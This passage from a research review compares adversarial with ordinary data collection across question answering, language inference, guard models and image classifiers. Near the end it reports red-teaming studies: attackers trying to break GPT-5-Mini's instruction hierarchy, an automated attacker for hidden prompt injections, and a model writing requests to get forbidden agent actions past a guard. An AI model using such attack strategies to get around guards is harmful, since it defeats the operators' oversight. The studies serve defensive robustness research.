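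Targeting can also fail with language models when there is no mismatch between models. Oh and colleagues used the model being trained to do the scoring and found no consistent gain.

*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between language models of different sizes. Its method scores each token (a word or part of a word), much as Mindermann and colleagues scored whole examples, by the difference in loss between the model in training and a copy that has also been trained on validation data. Training then uses only the highest-scoring tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 32.3 with random selection, 37.2 when a model with 1.1 billion parameters selected the data, and 43.8 when it selected its own. The smaller model's selection gave about 43% of the gain from self-selection. The method regularly updates the copy because, Wang and colleagues argue, scores from a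 fixed copy go out of date even within a single training run.

Selection transfers more easily between models when the score describes the example itself instead of a model's difficulty with it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) uses content to score training examples for models that handle both pictures and text. The data its 7-billion-parameter scoring models selected still had an advantage when used to train a model 14 times smaller. In a separate test on a pool of about seven million examples, the method beat random sampling by 1.86 points with 5% of the data and by 0.34 points with 30%.

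Pandia and colleagues found that the best of their five difficulty scores varied between datasets but was the same for Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. This suggests that results from one model can help in choosing a score for another of similar size, but it does not show that examples selected by one model would be useful for training another. Pandia and colleagues leave transfer between models of different sizes to future work.

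None of these experiments trained a successor model on attack data collected against its predecessor and compared the result with training on a random sample of equal size. Until someone runs that comparison, a team that expects to replace its filter has good reason to spend part of its budget on random examples and to keep the unlabelled prompts, so that it can use the new filter to select from them.

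## Question answering: a randomised trial of questions written to fool a model

The cases so far mostly compare rules for choosing among existing examples. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) instead reports a randomised trial that compared adversarial with ordinary data collection. The models had to answer questions about a short passage by highlighting the words that contained the answer. Researchers already tested models on adversarially written questions, but *Dynabench* (2021), which describes the platform the trial adapted, called it "less clear" whether such questions were useful in general for training.

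### How the trial worked

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage and marking the answers. The adversarial writers earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of writing against a model and being offered the bonus.

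A question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer had an F1 score below 40%. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, whereas exact match requires the same words. If the correct answer is "New York" and the model highlights "New York City", exact match is zero but F1 is 80%, so the question's writer earns no bonus.

BERT and ELECTRA had both been trained on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Other workers checked about a fifth of the new questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of those checked were invalid. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced roughly 50,000 questions per group.

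### Three training sets of equal size

Suppose someone wrote five questions about a passage and three of them fooled BERT. The first training set included those three. The second included three chosen at random from the same five, and the third included three chosen at random from the five ordinary questions about the passage. Repeating this for every passage with at least one question that fooled BERT gave three sets of 11,330 questions each. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three sets of about 14,600 each.

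Comparing the second and third sets shows the effect of asking people to fool a model. The same people wrote the first and second sets, so comparing those shows the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled it.

That second contrast is weaker than it looks. The BERT training sets contain an average of 3.3 questions per passage, so at least about two-thirds of the random picks must also have fooled BERT. The ordinary set is also partly targeted, because it covers only passages on which an attack had succeeded. BERT matched 32.5% of the ordinary answers exactly, only slightly more than the 29.6% it matched on the random picks and far below its 73.3% on held-out Natural Questions. Part of the drop from 73.3% is probably due to the difference between search queries and questions that paid workers write about a passage in front of them.

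### Gains on adversarial tests and losses elsewhere

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on each training set and averaged the results over ten runs. They tested the models on three sets of adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), each containing only questions that one particular model answered wrongly. Those models were BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, an older and weaker network. They also tested on the original development set (the held-out part of Natural Questions) and on 12 datasets from a 2019 competition on generalisation, which cover subjects such as news, biomedicine and school textbooks. One of the 12 is a version of Natural Questions, so it is not really a new domain.

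The table shows exact-match percentages for RoBERTa, which none of the question writers had tried to fool. The first three rows use the questions collected with BERT, and the last column is an unweighted average.

| Training data | Beat RoBERTa | Beat BERT | Beat BiDAF | Original development set | 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 |
| Random adversarial picks | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 42.6 |
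| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 51.0 | 43.9 |
| Original data only | 15.7 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 73.5 | 46.6 |
| Original + successful attacks | 25.2 | 35.9 | 49.6 | 72.6 | 42.2 |
| Original + random picks | 24.6 | 35.7 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 47.0 |
| Original + ordinary questions | 16.1 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 73.0 | 47.7 |

Models trained on successful attacks scored 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points higher on the three adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions. (The paper's text gives 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2, which are the gains in the table after adding the original data.) Training on the random picks worked about as well as training on the successful attacks, so most of the benefit came from asking people to fool a model, and keeping only the successful attacks had no clear further benefit.

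Keeping only the successful attacks lowered RoBERTa's scores. On the original development set, RoBERTa scored about the same after training on random picks as after training on ordinary questions, but over nine points lower after training on successful attacks. Across the 12 datasets, it scored 1.3 points lower with random picks than with ordinary questions, and a further 4.6 points lower with successful attacks. Even on a held-out random sample of new questions from the same adversarial writers, it scored lowest after training on successful attacks, at 64.9%, compared with 67.0% after ordinary questions and 70.3% after random picks.

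The ranking across the 12 datasets was the same when the model being trained was BERT, with averages of 23.4%, 30.2% and 33.2%. It was also the same when RoBERTa was trained on the ELECTRA collection, but the gaps were small, with averages of 43.4%, 45.0% and 45.6%.

DROP was an exception among the 12 datasets. Its questions often require arithmetic or counting, and people had written them to defeat a model. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on DROP when trained on successful attacks, 38.1% when trained on random picks and only 24.4% when trained on ordinary questions. The averages on the other 11 datasets are 38.3%, 43.0% and 45.7%, so ordinary questions have a clearer lead when DROP is excluded.

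Attack data can remain useful for a different model. In the trial, RoBERTa improved substantially on the adversarial tests after training on questions written against BERT, whereas ELECTRA did not improve significantly after training on questions written against ELECTRA itself. In 2020, Bartolo and colleagues had likewise found that a mismatch between the attacked model and the trained model made little difference. On questions that RoBERTa could not answer after ordinary training, its F1 score was 39.9 after training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Attacks that people write seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share, more than examples chosen by uncertainty scores do.

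### Adding the original data

In practice, a team would usually add attack data to the data it already has. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 23,100 original questions to the training data, RoBERTa's scores on the original development set rose to 72.6%, 72.8% and 73.0%. This recovered nearly all of the loss from the 73.5% it reached when trained on the original data alone. Its gains on the adversarial tests barely changed. When ELECTRA was the model being trained, however, mixing the data removed the advantage on those tests.

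Mixing did not always protect performance in new domains. Adding successful attacks on BERT lowered RoBERTa's average on the 12 datasets from 46.6% to 42.2%, a drop that a team checking only its original development set would have missed. Random picks raised the average by 0.4 points and ordinary questions by 1.1. With the ELECTRA collection, all three mixtures beat the original data, at 48.3%, 49.1% and 49.9%.

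*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) reports better results from mixing. RoBERTa first trained on 87,599 ordinary questions from SQuAD, a collection that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Adding 30,000 adversarial questions raised exact match from 73.2% to 74.2% on SQuAD and from 16.1% to 43.4% on questions that had beaten RoBERTa. The comparison did not test adding 30,000 ordinary questions instead, so it cannot separate the benefit of adversarial data from that of more data.

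The researchers then trained a generator to write many more questions. It worked best when trained on both kinds of human-written question. In samples of 30 generated questions, 28 were valid after mixed training, compared with 23 after training on adversarial questions alone. Adding the generated questions to the human-written ones improved results on nine of the same 12 datasets.

### How the questions differed

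The adversarial writers avoided questions that BERT answered well. In the development sets, "when" questions made up 13% of the ordinary questions, 9% of the random adversarial picks and 4% of the successful attacks. The share of "who" questions also fell across the three groups, from 19% to 16% to 14%, while the share of "what" questions rose from 37% to 44% to 52%. Successful attacks therefore contained fewer examples of some common question types, which would explain some of the loss on other datasets. Questions about dates followed a similar pattern with ELECTRA.

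In samples of 100 questions, 18 of the random picks needed numerical reasoning, compared with 11 of the successful attacks and 7 of the ordinary questions. The higher share may have helped with DROP. The samples are small, though, and the ELECTRA collection showed no such difference.

Selecting questions that a model gets wrong also tends to select bad questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. A model that answers all 50 properly will be counted as fooled 50 times. If it also fails on 200 valid questions, 20% of the questions that appear to fool it are mislabelled, compared with 5% of a random sample. Like the unlearnable pictures and questions that active learning favoured, these examples take up training time without teaching the model the right answer.

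Kaushik and colleagues do not report how common such errors were, but they give some possible examples. One question that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks two things when the format allows only one answer. A few writers asked about the numbers printed in a passage instead of its subject, despite instructions not to. In the 2020 collection, every question had fooled the model it was written against, and people found the questions harder when the model was stronger. At least one of three other people could reproduce the marked answer for 88% of the questions that fooled BiDAF, 85% of those that fooled BERT and 83% of those that fooled RoBERTa.

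Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question to edit until the model fails. That could keep the mix of question types closer to normal, but they did not test it.

### A study that found the opposite

Later in 2021, in *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues also assigned writers at random and tested on the same 12 datasets, but found that adversarial questions clearly helped. ELECTRA's average F1 score was 58.8 after training on adversarial questions and 52.0 after training on ordinary ones. The adversarial questions took only slightly longer to write, with a median of 61.5 seconds against 57.2.

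The size of this gain is uncertain. Adversarial questions did better on all 12 datasets, but SearchQA and DROP accounted for over 40% of the total improvement. The SearchQA score rose from 16.5 to 36.6, but other sets of adversarial questions in the same study gave scores as low as 18.2, so chance may have contributed a good deal.

Those other sets exist because the study was mainly a test of software that suggests questions to the writers. It had 20 settings, with 2,000 questions in each. Across the 12 datasets, the 16 adversarial settings averaged 56.3 and the four ordinary ones averaged 53.3. The worst adversarial setting (54.5) scored slightly higher than the best ordinary one (54.3). The real benefit therefore seems more likely to be about three points than seven.

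These results may differ from those of Kaushik and colleagues because a smaller share of the attacks succeeded. The question writers in the later study faced a much stronger version of ELECTRA and fooled it with only 1.86% of their questions, or about 37 of the 2,000. The researchers also kept the failed attempts, so the model could answer almost every question in their training set, whereas most of the questions that Kaushik and colleagues picked at random had fooled BERT.

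The other settings support this explanation. Of the 16 adversarial settings, the three with the lowest fooling rates (1.86% to 2.41%) had the three highest average scores on the 12 datasets (57.6 to 58.8). The two settings with fooling rates above 9% averaged 55.2 and 55.5. The settings also differed in the suggestions writers received, so the fooling rate may not be the cause. Still, Bartolo and colleagues treat a higher fooling rate as a sign of better training data, while their own results in new domains suggest the opposite.

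The amount of data may also matter. Bartolo and colleagues used 2,000 questions per setting, less than a fifth of the number in the BERT trial, and suggest that the variety of adversarial questions helps most when data is scarce. When they added 2,000 SQuAD questions to both sets, the advantage shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

Quality control was also stricter. Three people checked every question, which would have removed many false successes. The passages were usually longer, which gave writers more material for difficult but fair questions. Bartolo and colleagues also chose the final version of each model partly by its score on adversarial questions, which may have favoured the adversarial sets.

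No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Both studies suggest that trying to fool a model matters more than whether the attempt succeeds, but their results differ on whether questions written this way are better training data for new domains than ordinary questions. Both collected only one round of questions against a fixed model, and later work on language inference got better results with many rounds.

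### Unfair test sets

Adversarial questions can also give misleading results as a test. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and share half of their errors. On a test made of A's 200 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. A test made of B's failures would reverse the result.

In the trial, questions chosen because they had fooled one model made other models look better by comparison. Before any training on the new questions, BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on the original development set, at 73.3% and 73.5%. On the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa scored 7.3%. ELECTRA had the highest score on the development set, at 74.2%, but on the questions that had fooled ELECTRA, it scored 0% and RoBERTa scored 49.2%. Similarly, a new safety filter will look better than the old one on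 prompts that fooled the old one, even if it is no better overall.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that tests containing only an older model's mistakes reward developers for making models that are different rather than better. A new model can top the ranking by making new mistakes, because the test does not cover them. The test also leaves out skills that the old model had mastered, so it cannot detect whether the new model has lost them.

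Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering a dataset against one model changes the ranking of 18 models. They took four existing datasets, removed the examples that simple classifiers could label correctly using one model's internal representations, and ranked all 18 models on the rest. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used its own representations, and none rose. Stronger filters also left a larger share of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the rankings depended heavily on the most disputed labels.

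There is less evidence on tests that people write, because few such tests exist. RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on two rounds of a language-inference test written to fool it. Phang and colleagues had only two suitable models to examine, so they drew no firm conclusion.

Filtering with several models reduces the problem. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) considers a test that keeps only the questions that few models on a panel can answer. A model on the panel affects whether a question is kept only when the other models' answers leave the decision open. The test then keeps the question if the model fails it and drops it if the model answers correctly, so being on the panel can never raise a model's score. In simulations with a set of programming tasks, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points when the panel had 8 models and by 0.39 points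 when it had 96.

A large panel does not help if its members are closely related. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models from that family, which had not voted, scored 0.66 points lower than with a more varied panel. Li also studied the questions that MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, kept from an older test. Two Llama 2 models and their descendants held four of the eight votes in its filter. Li established 36 cases in which two models ranked in one order on the full set of questions and the opposite order on those kept, and the model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama 2. Human reviewers had also removed some questions, so the panel may not be the only cause.

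*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) addresses bad questions by comparing models with people. It scores each question as

μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where μ is people's probability of answering correctly minus the models' probability, δ measures disagreement among human experts, and κ measures how well the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. If people have a 90% chance of answering correctly and models have a 50% chance, μ is 0.4. With κ = 0.2, the score is 0.48 if the experts agree (δ = 0) and 0.24 if δ = 1. A question that defeats people as often as models scores zero. This should remove many mislabelled questions, but the score still depends on which models supply the comparison.

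A fairer way to compare models is to have people try to fool each one with new examples and count how often they succeed. Bowman and Dahl propose competitions of this kind alongside ordinary tests. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports that people fooled a model trained with the generated questions 8.8% of the time and one trained without them 17.6% of the time.

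The unfairness does not explain the gains in the trial, because the trial compared differently trained versions of RoBERTa on the same test, and any excess difficulty applied equally to all of them. But the test questions resembled the adversarial training questions in style, which may explain part of the gains.

### Later work with large language models

No one appears to have repeated the randomised trial with large language models. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024), people wrote adversarial questions with a language model's help, but the researchers used them only for testing and left training on them to future work.

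In the closest comparison, a model wrote the questions instead of people. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues, 2025) adapted Llama 3 8B to answer questions about three commercial contracts. A stronger model repeatedly rewrote each training question to widen the gap between its own answers and Llama's, and Llama then trained on the stronger model's answers. Accuracy averaged 82.7% across the three contracts, against 75.8% after training on challenging questions that the stronger model had written without reference to Llama, and 69.5% with no extra training. The adversarial set was also about a third smaller.

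This result favours targeting, but its scope is narrower than the trial's. All 491 test questions concerned the same three contracts, so the test could not detect losses in other domains. The ordinary questions were not revised, and revision might have improved them even without a target. There was also no random sample of all the attempts to compare against.

*Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that turn users' requests into software calls. It compared training on about 5,100 requests from a generator trained to find the model's weaknesses with training on a similar number from an ordinary language model. Training on the adversarial requests gave higher overall accuracy. But the original model, which had neither kind of extra training, did best on requests that none of the available software could handle.

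## Language inference: twenty rounds against an updated model

In the question-answering trial, writers attacked models that never changed, so a writer who found a weakness could keep earning the bonus with the same trick. If the researchers retrain the model on the new examples, the trick should stop working and the writer has to find another one.

Some earlier projects had collected data in this way. ANLI, the adversarial part of the pool that Snijders and colleagues used, came from three rounds. *Dynabench* describes how the writers faced BERT in the first round, then a group of RoBERTa models trained partly on examples from earlier rounds. Models that scored over 90% on the ordinary datasets SNLI and MNLI could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds. Replacing some ordinary training data with the same amount of ANLI data improved performance, especially when the training set was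 small. A hate-speech project ran four rounds with trained analysts as writers, and its final model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests.

Neither project had a parallel group writing ordinary examples. ANLI also took its third-round passages from new sources, so comparing its rounds does not isolate the effect of updating the model.

### Three arms and a separate test

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty rounds and included such a group. The model had to decide whether a passage entails, or implies, a sentence. For example, "Three of the five ships reached port" entails "Some ships reached port" but not "Two ships sank", because the other two may have turned back.

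The experiment had three arms:

- In the ordinary arm, people wrote examples without a model.
- In the fixed-model arm, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the retrained-model arm, they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each arm collected 550 examples per round, or 11,000 over the twenty rounds, and other workers checked the labels. The starting model was a RoBERTa network trained on three existing inference datasets, according to *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, slides by Kiela (2022), one of the researchers.

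All the examples used the same ten passages, so each arm had 1,100 examples per passage, compared with five in the question-answering trial. Kiela explains that using ten passages made many rounds feasible and gave some hope of reaching saturation, the point at which further examples add little. The researchers also wanted passages that raised a broad range of linguistic problems and let them build a test with wide coverage.

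They wrote that test's 1,000 examples themselves, without a model, so it has neither the bias of a test made of one model's failures nor the style of adversarial training data. But experts who set out to cover many linguistic problems will probably include more rare and difficult ones than ordinary writers would. The test therefore measures breadth, which adversarial collection is supposed to improve, and may be a weaker measure of accuracy on typical examples.

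### Ordinary data led for four rounds

Training on ordinary examples gave the best results for the first four rounds. Training on examples written against a retrained model then overtook it and finished at 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors, which implies about 78.9% accuracy for ordinary examples. People scored 93.2%, so writing against a retrained model closed a little over a third of the gap between ordinary examples and human performance.

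The 5.5-point difference is unlikely to come from the choice of the 1,000 test examples. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference is more than three standard errors from zero. This calculation covers only the choice of test examples. Each arm had a single twenty-round sequence, so it is hard to say how much the result would change with other writers.

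Ordinary data's early lead resembles the result in image classification, where typical examples helped most when labels were scarce but the advantage reversed as the budget grew. After four rounds, each arm had 2,200 examples, and the ordinary ones had probably covered the common patterns better. But the number of examples and the number of rounds grew together, so the crossover could depend on either. A team that collected 11,000 examples in two large rounds might not see the same reversal. Separating the two explanations would require arms with the same total number of examples but different batch sizes.

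In the question-answering trial, adversarial questions brought no gain in new domains. The number of examples alone cannot explain this, because the trial's BERT training sets were about as large as the language inference sets. The trial also had only one round, a fixed model and far more passages, and any of these differences could be responsible.

### Fixed and retrained models

The difference between the ordinary and retrained-model arms combines the effect of giving writers a model to fool with the effect of repeatedly updating that model. The fixed-model arm makes it possible to separate the two.

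Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a different language model, on each of the three datasets. It scored 83.1% with ordinary examples, 84.6% with examples written against the fixed model and 85.8% with examples written against the retrained one. Writing against a fixed model therefore added 1.5 points, and retraining that model added another 1.2. On this evidence, a team that could not retrain the model would still get about half of the benefit.

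The split of the 2.7-point difference into steps of 1.5 and 1.2 points is very uncertain, because those steps correspond to 15 and 12 test answers out of 1,000. If the scores are treated as independent, even the full difference is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since ALBERT answered the same questions each time. The three arms came out in the order the researchers expected, but the sizes of the two steps could easily differ in a repeat.

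The size of the advantage also depends on the model. ALBERT made 16% fewer errors with the retrained-model data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. With the ordinary data, using ALBERT instead of RoBERTa raised accuracy by about 4.2 points, almost as much as RoBERTa gained from switching to the retrained-model data. Still, examples written to fool one model remained useful for another, as they had in question answering.

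### How the examples changed

The adversarial examples were harder than the ordinary ones and more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure. They also contained fewer annotation artefacts, patterns that reveal the label without any need to understand the passage. For instance, if writers tend to add "not" when they need a sentence that doesn't follow from the passage, a model can score well just by looking for "not".

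Trying to fool a model discourages such habits. If the model has learnt to associate "not" with one label, it will get most sentences that fit this pattern right, so the writer has to break the pattern to fool it. But if the model is never updated, writers can develop new habits that keep fooling it. Retraining teaches the model these habits, so they stop working. Wallace and colleagues argue that many rounds can cover much more of a task than the one to three rounds used in earlier studies, which found mixed benefits.

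Kiela reports that the retrained models grew stronger over the rounds, and a stronger model should be harder to fool. But a falling fooling rate alone is weak evidence of improvement, because writers may also tire or run out of ideas. The hate-speech project offers a way to tell these explanations apart. Its models' error rates fell over the four rounds, and the later models had the highest accuracy on the examples from every round. The examples from later rounds were also harder for the models, so the writers had evidently not given up.

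Writers may concentrate on the latest weakness while the model forgets what it learnt earlier, so that the same failures return a few rounds later. *Dynabench* recommends testing on every past round as well as on good fixed tests. It also suggests targeting several different models so that the examples don't depend too heavily on one.

### The comparison at equal cost

The three arms had equal numbers of examples, but adversarial examples cost about twice as much. *Dynabench* gives similar figures for earlier datasets, with creating and checking an example costing about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for ANLI.

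When an adversarial example costs twice as much as an ordinary one, ordinary data is the better purchase for small budgets. Ordinary data was already ahead after four rounds of each, and the money for four adversarial rounds ($2,200 at $1.00 per example) would buy eight ordinary ones. Unless the extra examples did harm, the additional four rounds would have widened the lead.

With a large budget, ordinary data might catch up if the team bought twice as much. The price of 11,000 adversarial examples would buy 22,000 ordinary ones, or forty rounds. To reach 84.4%, the additional examples would have to remove 26% of the errors that remain after training on the first 11,000. At ANLI and MNLI prices, the same money would buy only about 17,200 ordinary examples, which would have to achieve the same reduction.

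Such a large gain seems unlikely with ten passages, since the ordinary writers had already produced 1,100 examples about each one and later examples would increasingly repeat earlier ones. It would be more plausible with a constant supply of new passages. The evidence from this experiment therefore favours adversarial collection at equal cost, but by less than at equal numbers of examples, and it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold for larger datasets.

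The price of an adversarial example also depends on which examples the team counts. If it pays only for those that fool the model, the price will rise as the model improves. For example, *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to give trusted instructions priority over conflicting ones, then asked 127 paid red-teamers to attack the model with and without this training. Without it, the attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks and made an average of 33 attempts per task. With it, they succeeded on 11.7% and made an average of 52 attempts. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, so each success took roughly four times as many attempts.

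A team can avoid most of this increase by also keeping the failed attempts, which made good training data in question answering. Software can also reduce the writing time. In the later question-answering study by Bartolo and colleagues, ordinary collection took a median of 56.3 seconds per question, and 0.63% of the questions fooled the model. Kiela reports that adversarial writers whose software suggested both questions and answers took 43.8 seconds and fooled it 6.08% of the time. If that result carries over to language inference, most of the price difference could disappear.

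### How far ten passages can stand for the task

Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on two established datasets, HANS and the "mismatched" part of MNLI, and no arm had an advantage on either. HANS tests whether a model wrongly predicts that a passage entails any sentence made up of the passage's words. The mismatched part of MNLI contains kinds of text that are missing from MNLI's training data.

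The result on HANS is the more surprising, because the adversarial data had fewer artefacts and HANS tests whether a model relies on an artefact. The models may have learnt to avoid shortcuts only when reading the ten passages, or 11,000 examples may have been too few to change much in a model already trained on several large datasets. Either way, performance improved on the passages the writers worked with, and the experiment gives no sign of a benefit elsewhere.

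With so few passages, the result is also less certain than you would expect from a test of 1,000 examples. Suppose the advantage of the retrained-model arm varies between passages with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average over ten passages would then have a standard error of about 3.2 points, no matter how many examples each passage had. An advantage of 5.5 points would be less convincing as evidence about an eleventh passage than about the ten tested.

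The design may also exaggerate the value of an adversary. People who must write over a thousand sentences about the same passage will soon use up the obvious ones, and if familiar tricks no longer work on the model, they have a reason to try others. In an ordinary project, each new passage brings new vocabulary, facts and sentence structures, so the writers depend less on a model for variety.

Ten passages are still a reasonable stand-in for some narrow applications. For example, a company whose chatbot answers questions about a few products can collect thousands of examples about them. General language inference is much broader, and covering 10,000 passages as densely as the ten in this experiment would take 11 million examples per arm.

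### Why further rounds may stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed what repeated rounds can achieve in principle. In their model, people find all the current classifier's mistakes in every round. The next classifier trains on an equal mixture of the original data and each set of mistakes found so far, and its error on that mixture is at most ε. The final prediction is a majority vote among all the classifiers.

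Suppose ε is 1%, so the first classifier is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. Its mistakes make up half of the second classifier's training mixture. The second classifier is wrong on at most 1% of that mixture, so it is wrong on at most 2% of the first classifier's mistakes. The two are therefore wrong together on at most 0.02% of all inputs. Applying the same reasoning to the third classifier shows that at least two of the three are wrong together on at most 0.11% of inputs. A majority vote therefore reduces the error from order ε to order ε².

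Further rounds are not guaranteed to improve the result. By the twentieth classifier, each earlier set of mistakes makes up only a twentieth of the mixture, so a classifier with an error of 1% on the whole mixture could be wrong on up to 20% of any one set, and old mistakes can return. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems the error of the vote never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds there are. A scheme that runs several sequences of rounds and combines their results lowers the error to the order of ε³.

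Wrong labels make the problem worse. If more than a share ε of the inputs have random labels, no classifier can learn them all, so these inputs keep appearing among the mistakes and eventually make up a substantial part of the training mixture. Unlearnable questions filled the batches in visual question answering in much the same way. Checking the labels, as Wallace and colleagues did, should limit this, but it cannot resolve examples on which people disagree.

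Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10 images. They kept only examples that an initial classifier had labelled correctly, so that perfect accuracy was possible, and gave more weight to examples that later classifiers got wrong. The average error over 50 runs on SNLI and 100 on CIFAR-10 levelled off above zero.

The late gains in the twenty-round experiment are consistent with the theory. The theory assumes that each round reveals every mistake, but the human writers contributed only 550 examples per round, so twenty real rounds may amount to only two or three theoretical ones. The simulations only reweighted existing examples, so they cannot show when human writers would stop finding useful new sentences. They do suggest that a team should check for continued progress instead of assuming that more rounds will help.

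### Repeated rounds since 2022

In much of the recent work on repeated rounds, models write the adversarial examples, partly because automated attackers have become very capable. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, reports that its attacker substantially outperformed human red-teamers on a set of tasks involving instructions hidden in content a model reads.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, automated the procedure for language inference. In each round, a language model writes candidate sentences, and the system keeps those that fool the current classifier if three other models all agree with the intended label. It then groups the failures by type and learns which types improve the classifier most after retraining, with a penalty for forgetting earlier skills. Unlike simple repeated collection, this method screens out many bad labels and does not assume that every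 failure is equally useful. But the three models may share blind spots, and requiring them all to agree will discard valid examples that are hard for every model.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing fixed and retrained opponents. The researchers trained a guard model to block actions by an AI agent that broke a stated policy, such as a transfer above a $500 limit. Over ten rounds, an attacking model wrote requests meant to get forbidden actions past the guard, and the researchers retrained the guard after each round. In one run the attacker's list of strategies stayed fixed, and in the other it grew from 18 to 25. Since the guard changed in both runs, the comparison tests whether the attacker should adapt.

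Attacks got past the untrained guard 19.63% of the time. Training against the fixed list reduced this to 10.84%, and training against the growing list to 8.22%, though the share of harmless requests blocked rose slightly. Most of the improvement came without any new strategies. On less familiar scenarios, the growing list's advantage over the fixed list was 1.32 points, with a 95% interval that just reached zero. Its advantage on familiar scenarios was clearer, but came mainly from blocking actions that the guard trained on the fixed list had flagged for checking, and it disappeared when Shang and colleagues counted those flags as blocks. They ran each version only once.

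People still supply targeted examples in robotics, where a person can take over and demonstrate the correct movement when a robot is about to fail. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes clothes-folding experiments in which adding expert demonstrations brought diminishing returns, while corrections at the current system's points of failure kept improving it. Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in their later rounds, although a correction also shows the robot how to recover, which an ordinary demonstration may never do.

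*Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) likewise found that difficult demonstrations could outperform larger conventional datasets, though each demonstration took slightly longer. People changed the scene or the instructions while another person controlled the robot. They were not trying to fool a model, so the result supports using deliberately varied and difficult data but not the extra step of updating a model for people to fool.

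## Image classifiers trained against small perturbations

In the language experiments, people had to think up each adversarial question or sentence. With images, an algorithm can make an adversarial example by slightly changing the pixels of a labelled picture. The original label should still be right, because such a small change rarely alters what the picture shows.

Adversarial training on images uses the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues, which looks for the allowed change to each image that most increases the loss. The standard setting for CIFAR-10 allows every colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Trying every combination of changes is impossible, so most teams use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

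x ← clip( x + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each colour value would increase or decrease the loss. PGD moves every value by α, typically 2 levels, in the direction that increases the loss, and the clip undoes any change beyond the limit of 8. After about ten of these steps, the classifier trains on the altered image with its original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for each training step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

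The formula targets the worst change to each image but treats all images alike. A team could also choose which images people label, give some images more weight in training, or save computation by attacking only some of them.

### Choosing which images to label

Active learning does not produce robust classifiers by itself. In *DRE*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared random sampling with ten other acquisition functions on four datasets, in six combinations of dataset and network. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, which counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. With ordinary training, no acquisition function produced a network that classified more than 0.20% of attacked images correctly, although accuracy on unaltered images reached 99.69%.

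They then trained on attacked versions of the labelled images. On CIFAR-10, for example, they started with labels for 1,000 random images and added 500 per round up to 25,000. They repeated each experiment three times and trained 15,105 networks in all. In the final round, random sampling gave more robust networks than each of the ten acquisition functions in all six combinations. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in three of these combinations, first unaltered and then under AutoAttack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

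| Rule | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.3 / 63.9 | 81.3 / 28.2 | 75.3 / 37.4 |
| Entropy | 98.5 / 51.9 | 71.0 / 21.6 | 71.7 / 32.0 |
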